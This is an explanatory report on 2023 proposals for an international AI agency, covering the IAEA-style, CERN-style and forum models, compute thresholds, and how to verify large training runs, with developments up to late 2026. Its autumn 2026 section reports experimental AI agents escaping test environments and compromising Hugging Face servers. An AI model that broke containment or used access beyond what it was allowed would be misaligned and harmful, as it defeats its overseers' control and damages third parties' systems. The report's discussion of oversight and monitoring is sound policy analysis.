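# International AI institutions proposed in 2023: how researchers classified them and where each put compute monitoring

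## Background: the question, the organizations taken as models, and AI compute

An international AI institution is an organization through which states study artificial intelligence together, agree on rules for it, check that the rules hold, or build AI systems in common. The idea is older than today's AI: France and Canada wanted an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018, as *International AI Institutions*, a review of the literature, recounts. But 2023 turned it into a research topic. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, politicians and company heads began to speak of a world agency for AI, and researchers set about working out what such an agency would do. The review counts 49 proposals for new AI bodies. The main steps of 2023 came quickly:

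- April: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI.
- May: OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could, among other things, track the use of computing power, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*.
- June: UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on the 12th that he would favor an agency inspired by the IAEA, and that he meant to set up an advisory body on AI, as China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) reported. Only the UN's 193 member states could create the agency itself, he told reporters in VOA's account.
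- July: Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four kinds of body that could share the work.
- August: Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies.
- October: Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single consortium with a worldwide monopoly on developing the most advanced AI.
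- November: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- December: the UN's new advisory body published its interim report.

### The case for acting internationally

Ho and colleagues give four reasons for international oversight of advanced AI, by which they mean highly capable, general-purpose systems. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so part of the case for oversight came from people at companies it would cover.

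The most important reason for international governance is that AI can cause harm across borders. AI systems of 2023 could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and scan software for weaknesses, and a person in one country can use a system built in another against people in a third. An accident with a widely used system could also affect many countries. Ho and colleagues infer that national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it, because it doesn't stop models from being trained under lax rules abroad. They expect this problem to grow because, by the estimates they cite, the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years, which would in time put harmful capabilities within reach of many more people.

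Competition makes this worse, because a government that expects economic or military gains from AI has a motive to regulate its own developers lightly. Opponents of regulation were already invoking national competitiveness in 2023. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that even rivals who would all rather test their systems more carefully may still cut corners, because none of them can verify that the others are being as careful. This explains the interest in agreements that include monitoring, although Ho and colleagues concede that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very hard to achieve.

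Their remaining reasons concern the benefits of AI. Where national rules differ, a developer may decline to export to a country whose rules it finds unsuitable, because compliance costs money and it may fear that its technology will be misused or stolen there. Access to AI is also unequal. Many countries lack the internet service, computing power or trained people needed to use advanced systems, and commercial developers have little reason to build for their needs.

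Cross-border harm and competition give an institution reason to monitor compute, while mismatched rules and unequal access give it little or no reason to. Ho and colleagues make the same distinction. In their scheme, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help with geopolitical rivalry and might help with safe development, but would not help harmonize regulation or spread the technology. A proposal can therefore be a serious answer to mismatched rules and unequal access without covering who would monitor the chips.

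Nor does the case lead directly to a new organization. *International AI Institutions* lists five approaches, and only the last two create new bodies. A state can regulate alone in ways that have effects abroad, as with export controls on chips, lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, existing organizations can adapt, and states can create new bodies, either modelled on older institutions or without precedent. The review studies new bodies, but it warns that proposals modelled on organizations from decades ago often underestimate how much has changed since, and that states now tend to extend old institutions before founding new ones. The warning seems fair for mismatched rules in particular, because if one large market's rules become the de facto standard for exporters everywhere, much of the harmonizing happens without a treaty. It is less convincing for competition, where the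 problem is that a state acting alone fears falling behind.

### The organizations taken as models

Six organizations recur in the proposals, one of which never existed.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research and reports to governments, whose representatives approve its key documents line by line, but it issues no rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for civil aviation and monitors whether states adopt and enforce them. A state can close its airspace to flights from a jurisdiction that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work against money laundering, and many states outside its membership follow its standards because they see an advantage in it.

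The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shavit explains that the agency appeals to people who think about AI because its inspectors had to learn to tell permitted uses of a machine from forbidden ones. The same kinds of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb.

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share equipment that few of them could afford alone. The United States proposed the Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations in 1946 as the centerpiece of the Baruch Plan. The Authority would have owned or managed the dangerous parts of nuclear technology in every country, which would have made it the only one of the six organizations with a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and states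 never created the Authority.

These precedents are weaker models for AI than their frequent citation suggests. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, called such analogies a useful start but added that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. One difference is that billions of people already use AI, so an AI agency would first have to decide which small part of the field to cover, for example by setting a compute threshold.

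### Compute, and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The chips adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts its training data well. The size of the run is the total number of FLOP this takes. For a typical language model, that is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta reports in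 *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a developer must report a training run, accept supervision of it, or refrain from it. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A few months later, no publicly known model had reached that threshold, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

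### Why compute looked easier to watch than data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and compute, and a regulator could in principle monitor any of the three. Sastry and colleagues argue for monitoring compute on four grounds, and it is the only one of the three that they rate high on all four.

AI compute is detectable because training at the frontier takes thousands of specialized chips in one place, with the electricity and cooling to match. Amazon's cloud division had announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Researchers they cite counted only about 140 data centers in the world above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and while one user occupies it nobody else can use it.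 Access to an algorithm is harder to restrict once it has been published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas no comparable measure exists for a research team's skill. Finally, compute has few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the main type of chip used for AI training. A handful of governments could therefore track most of the world's AI chips from the factory onward, though in 2023 they mostly did not. Hausenloy and colleagues observed that almost any commercial buyer could purchase Nvidia's H100 chips and that nobody tracked them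 afterwards.

Hardware is therefore easier to detect than training. A satellite image can reveal a large data center, but most large data centers do general-purpose computing, and someone determined enough might build one underground. Shavit notes that training a model for medicine takes the same machines as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. To learn more, an inspector needs records from the operator or the chips, and methods for that were still being designed in 2023. Once training has finished, anyone with a copy of the model can duplicate it undetected and run it on far less hardware, so a body that monitors compute has to act before or during training. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and a less reliable one where algorithms improve quickly.

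### One training run in three countries

To compare the proposals, this report uses an invented example in which a company trains a model on 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives a formula for estimating training compute in its methods page *Estimation*. The formula multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

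20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The inputs are realistic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second for the H100, which is close to 10¹⁵. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists twice that because it assumes the chip can skip zeros in the calculation. An inspector who used NVIDIA's figure without adjusting the utilization would double the estimated size of the run. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent with up to 16,000 H100s when it trained Llama 3.

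Epoch AI estimates, from second-hand reports about the hardware and training duration, that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical run is about three times as large, which would have put it at the frontier in 2023. Its total falls between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it passes after about two weeks, and the American threshold of 10²⁶, which it would need about 145 days to reach. The cluster's 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second is well below the 10²⁰ at which the US order required owners to report a computing cluster.

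Real training runs have since grown larger than the invented example. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took more than seven times as much compute. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), one Microsoft site in Atlanta could by then complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. It would finish the invented run in about four days.

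An AI company might have its headquarters in country A, rent chips from a cloud provider's data center in country B, and sell the finished product in country C. Each government can see part of this. Country A can question the managers, but the machines are outside its territory. Country B can inspect the building and read the electricity meter, and still not know what a foreign tenant is computing. Country C first sees the model when it goes on sale, after training is over, though if the model is dangerous, the harm may well occur there.

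The same questions apply to each proposed institution. Would it learn about this run early enough to matter, and from whom? If it objected to what it learned, what could it do?

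## Calls from outside the laboratories for an international AI agency

Most of the people who called for an international AI agency in 2023 worked outside the companies it would oversee. They included academics, former heads of state, campaigners and the UN Secretary-General. They meant different things by "agency". Some wanted a forum where experts and governments would meet and advise, some a regulator whose orders companies had to obey, and some an inspectorate that could examine AI systems and the places where companies train them. Compute monitoring would clearly be useful to an inspectorate but would be of almost no use to a forum.

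### What each caller asked for

In April 2023, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel warned of cybercrime, misinformation in the 2024 American election, newly designed toxins and perhaps, in the long run, a risk to humanity. They wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI that would bring experts together and build technical tools. The agency might measure how much misinformation circulates and how much of it comes from AI, develop methods for auditing chatbots, and give quick advice on new tools such as AutoGPT, a program that let amateurs set several AI systems to work on a goal.

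*The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* offers two precedents, the IAEA and ICAO, without choosing between them. The IAEA has inspection rights. Marcus and Reuel call ICAO a softer model because countries make their own laws and take counsel from a global body. Governments, big business and society would support the agency, but Marcus and Reuel do not specify each one's share. They also do not mention monitoring compute. This fits the harms they discuss most, such as misinformation, which small models can also produce.

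The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* compared the proposal to Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal* and warned of a government that could monitor AI use and punish people for using it for unapproved purposes. This poorly describes a non-profit that convenes experts, though Marcus and Reuel invited some of this criticism by leaving open the option of following the IAEA model.

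Also in April, Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argued in *Wired* for a body with far more authority. According to *International AI Institutions*, it would take advice from industry but make binding decisions independently, and it could order a company to change a generative AI model or halt its use. Chowdhury was more specific about funding than anyone else who called for an agency that year. All companies that create or use generative AI would pay for the body with no conditions attached, presumably so that they could not influence their own regulator.

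The body Chowdhury proposed would cover the development, deployment and use of AI. But it could exercise its strongest power, halting the use of a model, without knowing how much compute went into that model. It would need the support of governments, because a company can ignore an order that no court in its own country will enforce. In June, Chowdhury and Sue Hendrickson wrote in *The Hill* that a global governance entity should aim for human flourishing rather than billions more for those building the technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023) at Harvard, where Chowdhury was a fellow.

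The investor Ian Hogarth focused less on regulating AI research than on who should conduct it. *The world's very big AI test* (Wright, 2023) cites an April *Financial Times* article in which he suggested that some kinds of AI research might have to be put "in the hands of an intergovernmental organization", which would remove the profit motive. Such an organization would know what its own chips were doing, but it would still need someone to check whether others were doing the same research. The consortium proposed in October had the same problem.

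In May, the Elders, a group of independent former world leaders, called on countries to ask the International Law Commission, through the UN General Assembly, to draft a treaty creating an International AI Safety Agency. The Commission is the UN's expert body for developing international law. The agency would follow the example of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, keep powerful AI within safety protocols, and help share the benefits with poorer countries. Whether it would monitor compute, and who would fund it, would depend on the treaty. The Commission works slowly; it took up the law of treaties in 1949, and states adopted the resulting convention in 1969.

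PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, also called for an International AI Safety Agency but specified its powers. The agency would approve or refuse the deployment of AI systems and all new training runs above a certain size. This was the only call from outside the laboratories to give an agency power over training before it begins. The agency would need to know the planned size of a run to use that power, so the proposal depends on compute monitoring, whether by the agency or by national governments.

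The names of the proposed bodies were therefore not a reliable sign of their powers. Besides the two proposals for an International AI Safety Agency, there were two for an International AI Organization. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, had earlier proposed one as a forum that would set non-binding standards from a neutral country. The organization that Trager and his co-authors proposed in August 2023 would certify jurisdictions and rely on trade barriers to enforce its standards.

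Guterres had favored the IAEA model in June. In July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he welcomed calls by some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. The powers of these bodies range from conducting inspections to only assessing research, so the choice of model would have largely determined the new entity's powers. Guterres left that choice and the budget to the member states.

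Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reportedly sounded out President Biden about an international AI body around his visit to Washington in June 2023. He announced the summit that met at Bletchley Park in November, but published no design for such a body.

### How OpenAI's proposal differed

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement proposing an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea soon afterwards, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, restrict deployment, and set the level of security around a model.

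These powers are stronger than most outsiders asked for, and a company that the agency would inspect proposed them. But the founders would limit the agency's authority to projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and would exempt developers below it from licenses and audits. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use could make the scheme workable. They proposed that companies first adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then impose them.

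The disagreement with Marcus and Reuel or with Chowdhury is therefore partly about which harms matter. Misinformation and biased hiring advice come from systems already in use, including small ones, and an agency that monitored only systems above a high compute threshold would miss most of them. For those who fear a future system that its developers cannot control, the size of a training run is one of the few warnings available before the system exists. PauseAI and OpenAI shared that fear, and they were the two that put a threshold at the center of their proposals. PauseAI wanted an agency to act first, by granting permission before a large run began, while OpenAI would begin with the companies' own promises.

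| Caller (2023) | Strongest power | Who would pay | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Reuel | Convene experts, build tools, advise | Governments, business and society, shares open | Not mentioned |
| Chowdhury | Halt the use of a model | Companies that make or use generative AI | No stated role |
| Hogarth | Carry out certain AI research itself | Member states, by implication | Would know its own |
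| The Elders | For a treaty to decide | Member states, by implication | For a treaty to decide |
| Guterres | For member states to decide | Member states, by implication | For member states to decide |
| PauseAI | Refuse a training run | Member states, by implication | Approval above a set size |
| OpenAI | Inspect systems and restrict deployment | Not stated | Tracking, with a threshold |

Suppose, as in the hypothetical training run, that a company from country A trains a model on chips in country B and sells it in country C. Marcus and Reuel's agency could study the model once it was on sale, while Chowdhury's could order the company to withdraw it from country C, though the governments concerned would have to enforce the order.

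Under PauseAI's scheme, the company would need permission before it started if the limit matched the European threshold, but not if it matched the one in Biden's executive order. A company that means to hide its work will not apply. Catching it would require detecting its chips and electricity use in country B, which is the purpose of the tracking OpenAI's founders proposed. To stop such a company, an agency would need both tracking and the power to refuse permission.

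The outsiders were also less separate from the laboratories than their calls suggest. Chowdhury was one of eleven co-authors of the classification by Ho and colleagues, which researchers at Google DeepMind led and which includes both standard-setting and monitoring. Reuel co-wrote the certification proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), and two of her co-authors worked at Microsoft. Hogarth went into government and chaired the British taskforce that became the country's AI Safety Institute. Their later work gives some idea of what they thought feasible. By August, Reuel had endorsed a plan backed by trade barriers, which is much stricter than the agency she had described in April.

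### What the UN's advisory body recommended

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres appointed in October 2023, did not recommend an agency in either of its reports. The interim report of December 2023 described the functions that international governance should perform, from assessing where the technology is heading to holding states and companies to agreed norms. In that report, the body put off the choice of institution but wrote that it could not rule out a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level.

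The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The members had considered an international agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. They added that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Their lighter recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a fund, a network for building capacity and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat.

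In the same month, a group of AI scientists put their priorities in a similar order, though they were much more alarmed about AI. They warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity (Fortune, 2024). They wanted each country to set up its own authority for AI incidents first and, in the longer term, a new international body to prevent the development of dangerous models.

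States took up part of the UN program. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the final report with helping to bring about the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. When Guterres launched the Dialogue in September 2025, he presented it as a space where governments, industry and civil society could work out common solutions (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). Of the bodies that people called an agency in 2023, the Dialogue resembles only the forum. It gives every country a seat but no right to ask what another country is running in its data centers.

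Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, had both taken part in the advisory body's work and thought this was not enough. In July 2026, in the week that the Dialogue first met, they renewed the call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) gives the agency four jobs: keeping a global evidence base; supporting common standards for testing, incident reporting and monitoring; helping governments learn to regulate; and giving them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. The agency would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition of willing states, including Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore. They argue that waiting for everyone would mean paralysis and that the United States and China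 should not be able to hold up the start.

This agency is milder than the one Chesterman had earlier proposed under the same name, which would have set a red line against uncontrollable AI and autonomous weapons, enforced its rules in graduated steps, and used forensics to identify those responsible for "rogue" systems. Starting with a coalition may well be the quickest way to found an institution, but it weakens the case for compute monitoring. The two countries that Chesterman and Hall would not wait for are home to most of the companies that train the largest models. A coalition without them could inspect the hypothetical run if country B belonged to it, but the company could then rent chips outside the coalition.

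OpenAI's public position had also changed. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders asked for an authority that could carry out inspections and impose restrictions. On 2 July 2026, Altman asked in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework" for advanced AI. Chesterman and Hall describe it as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others, and complain that the UN does not appear in it.

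### The calls of autumn 2026

The idea of an international AI agency came back mainly because AI agents escaped during testing. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their isolated test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. On 13 October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded with an open letter. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations.

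The signatories asked organizations that develop, test or deploy AI models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately, starting with air-gapping (cutting the models off from the internet and other outside networks). They also wanted an international body to standardize safer ways of giving such models outside access and to keep a record of containment failures. Developers would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

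This job is narrower than anything proposed in 2023 and probably easier to start, since it needs no agreement on whether AI threatens humanity. But it depends on developers to report their own failures, and the proposed trigger is a model's capability for cyberattack, with no compute threshold. The body could not learn about the hypothetical training run while it was under way, though it might hear about the model later if the model escaped from a test and the company admitted it. However, an agency that monitored only training runs would have missed the Hugging Face breach, because the agents that carried it out were already developed enough to be put to work.

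Not everybody thought the body necessary. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. LeCun has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk. He may be right, but this barely weakens the proposal, since engineers learn from registries of engineering failures. Virkkunen's objection is stronger for Europe than for the rest of the world, because the AI Act chiefly governs models that companies offer on the European market, and an experimental agent being tested in another country can do harm before anyone offers it for sale.

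Two candidates to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, when he leaves office at the end of December 2026, also made proposals on AI governance. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated, said in September that the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In her remarks in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she named no agency and put her hopes in an agreement between the United States and China. According to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*, Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised a special body that would oversee the UN's own work on AI and might also create frameworks for safety and governance.

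Rafael Grossi, who ran the IAEA and so knows more about inspections than the other candidates for UN Secretary-General, did not want to copy the agency for AI. "Some people say we need an IAEA for AI", he said at a debate in July, but he argued that the diffuse way developers build models made that difficult. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as preferring a collaborative platform to define rules of behavior, with a human always in the loop.

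Guterres no longer called specifically for an agency. In September he called for global coordination and said that an international summit would make sense at the right moment. Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* reported this alongside President Trump's claim that week that warnings that AI might destroy humanity were a hoax. The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety sooner than Guterres had suggested, in Bridgetown on 23 November. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that he urged member states there to establish a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent and credible oversight. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quoted him asking states to "begin discussions" on the framework when he spoke to reporters at the close.

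According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, the organizers wanted common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways to assess risks. He noted that high-income countries had about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries had six. Most UN members would probably find an agency that lent them staff more useful than one that inspected data centers, since they have none to inspect.

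The next day Guterres went a little further before the Security Council. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and he said that the companies building these systems must be accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports no proposal for who would verify the risks. Three years earlier, in 2023, he had named an institution but had not specified its powers.

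### Could an agency verify anything?

Within weeks of OpenAI's statement, the Hudson Institute attacked the idea of modeling an AI agency on the IAEA. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against an overly broad agency without a specific mandate. That warning applies to several of the 2023 calls, which named the agency before giving it a task.

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, raised a more basic objection in October 2026. He thought an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was technically almost impossible. He argued in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that advanced work may be secret, that the technology has very many users, and that its products often have both civilian and military uses, spread quickly and can be built into many other systems.

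Kozyulin was answering calls for a comprehensive ban, and his reasons are good ones against a ban on using AI. They are weaker against an agency that looks only for very large training runs, because the data centers those runs need are hard to hide. Grossi's remark that developers build models in a diffuse way has the same weakness, since it describes the many small models much better than the few largest ones. Guterres said nearly the opposite in Bridgetown, warning that two countries and a limited number of companies held the capacity to turn AI into a weapon. Verification looks most feasible for the training of the largest models and close to hopeless for copies already in circulation, so an agency's prospects depend on which of these it has to check.

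A government can refuse verification even where it is feasible. CNA reported that, until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. If the US government can shut out a close ally's testers, an international inspectorate would have access to American systems only while that government allowed it.

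## How researchers sorted the proposals

It was hard to tell the proposed bodies' powers from their names, so in the summer of 2023 researchers began to sort them by what each would do. In July, Ho and his co-authors started from the problems that AI creates and worked towards institutions to address them. In September, the legal researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos instead collected existing proposals and grouped them in *International AI Institutions*. The two classifications overlap a good deal but differ on where compute monitoring belongs.

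### From problems to institutions

Ho summed up the method as three questions: which benefits and risks need managing internationally, what functions that requires, and which organizations could best provide them. Ho and colleagues list eight functions, or tasks. Four concern research and the spread of technology, and four concern making and enforcing rules. They judge whether each function would serve four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonizing regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk, meaning the rivalry that tempts states to regulate lightly.

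| Function | Spreading technology | Harmonizing regulation | Safe development and use | Geopolitical risk | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
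| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly |
| Control AI inputs, including compute | No | No | Maybe | Yes | None clearly |

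A "yes" seems to mean that the function would help if performed well, not that anyone could perform it well. For example, building consensus gets a "yes" for safe development, although Ho and colleagues later doubt that a commission with broad political representation would achieve it. They justify the ratings in a few pages of argument and use no scoring procedure, so the line between "maybe" and "yes" is a matter of judgment.

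The four institutions can't be derived from the ratings alone. Setting standards and helping states apply them have identical ratings, as do monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, and the two pairs serve mostly different objectives. Someone working only from the table might create one body to harmonize rules and another to oversee compliance and inputs, but probably not one for safety research, which has a single "maybe".

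Ho and colleagues also group the functions by whether they would support one another inside one organization and whether an existing organization offers a precedent. ICAO both sets standards and checks on states, so the Governance Organization might do both. States pool money for large research facilities at CERN, so safety research gets its own project. They admit that the grouping is loose, since existing organizations could take on the roles and the functions could be divided differently, and they do not claim that it is the most promising. They call the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pairing, and they think the Collaborative could grow into a leading safety project if it had the money.

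Ho and colleagues place compute under the eighth function, controlling AI inputs, which they define as managing or monitoring "models, compute, data and other ingredients of potentially dangerous technologies". They don't clearly assign this function to any of the four institutions. They describe the "Advanced AI Governance Agency" as having three functions (standards, help with implementation, and perhaps monitoring), and controlling inputs is not one of them. However, the original table puts the agency in its rulemaking half, which could suggest that it would control inputs as well. The only existing effort they list for the eighth function is the export controls through which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands bar the sale of certain chips and chipmaking machines to China.

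Their paper does mention compute elsewhere. To monitor compliance, the Governance Organization might rely on developers to register their own training runs, or on inspectors to detect and visit large data centers. States might also make access to computing resources conditional on joining. Exporting states would still decide whether to withhold chips.

Ho and colleagues leave the function unassigned partly because AI chips have so many harmless uses. They call the trade-offs of controlling inputs significant and mostly treat it as a longer-term measure, for when cheaper training has put dangerous systems within many people's reach. But controlling compute, if it works at all, works best early, while only a few companies can afford the training. At the rate they cite, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls a hundredfold in four years. Matching the hypothetical model would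 then cost about as much as running 200 chips for 90 days instead of 20,000, and 200 chips are easy to hide.

### From the literature to seven models

Maas and Villalobos sorted existing proposals into seven institutional models and listed the older organizations that people cite as examples of each. They count 35 commonly cited precedents, 24 that they think deserve more attention, and 49 proposals for AI. These inventory counts shouldn't be given much weight. The summary posted when *International AI Institutions* came out gave 47 proposals, and its table includes some that create no organization, such as a code of conduct for states. The table below gives the number of entries per model in that summary, which lists the Governance Organization twice.

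| Model | What it is for | Precedents | Entries | Examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establish what experts know | IPCC | 3 | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Bring states to agree on a response | OECD, G7, G20 | 6 | Marcus and Reuel's agency |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national rules | ICAO, FATF, IAEA | 6 | Advanced AI Governance Organization; IAIO; Chowdhury's body |
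| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous production, spread or use | IAEA safeguards, Nuclear Suppliers Group | 16 | Advanced AI Governance Organization; OpenAI's and PauseAI's agencies |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Contain incidents and keep relations stable | Financial Stability Board | 2 | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pool money, talent and equipment | CERN, Atomic Development Authority | 11 | AI Safety Project; MAGIC |
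| Distribution of benefits and access | Share a technology with those who lack it | Gavi, IAEA fuel bank | 4 | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Enforcement is by far the largest category, mainly because so many people proposed some version of an IAEA for AI. Compute monitoring also belongs here. Maas and Villalobos list export controls, verification, and the registration or tracking of key resources among this model's mechanisms. The proposals they place in this category include a registry of advanced AI chips and researcher Oliver Guest's idea for an agency that would verify compliance with training rules through on-site inspections and mechanisms built into the chips.

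CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, is an apt but neglected precedent among those they cite. Its secretariat keeps a database of the imports and exports that countries report. A similar database for chips would show when a country reported importing fewer chips than its suppliers reported shipping there. It could reveal that 20,000 H100s had reached a country before any training began, but not what whoever rented them planned to compute.

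Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to international governance, but their review mostly leaves aside the three that create no new institution: national rules with effects abroad, existing international law, and the adaptation of existing organizations. The 49 proposals they cover therefore include many plans for controlling chips but not the strongest control over AI compute operating in 2023, the American-led restrictions on chip exports, which consisted of national rules.

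### What the four institutions leave out

The four institutions that Ho and his co-authors proposed cover five of the seven models, because the Governance Organization counts as both coordination and enforcement. None of the four covers political consensus-building or emergencies.

The first gap is smaller than it looks, since the Governance Organization would also set norms. But the scheme lacks a place for governments to bargain, such as the G7 or the regular conferences of the countries in the UN climate convention. The Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree about the risks, but governments can accept the same risk assessment and still want different rules. Ho and colleagues expect that intrusive monitoring would depend on a negotiated agreement, and they describe negotiating verification as always fraught, yet their scheme gives no institution the job of hosting these negotiations.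 A forum would not guarantee success. Maas and Villalobos warn that broad forums tend to settle for the lowest common denominator, and that an agreement without binding force may have little effect.

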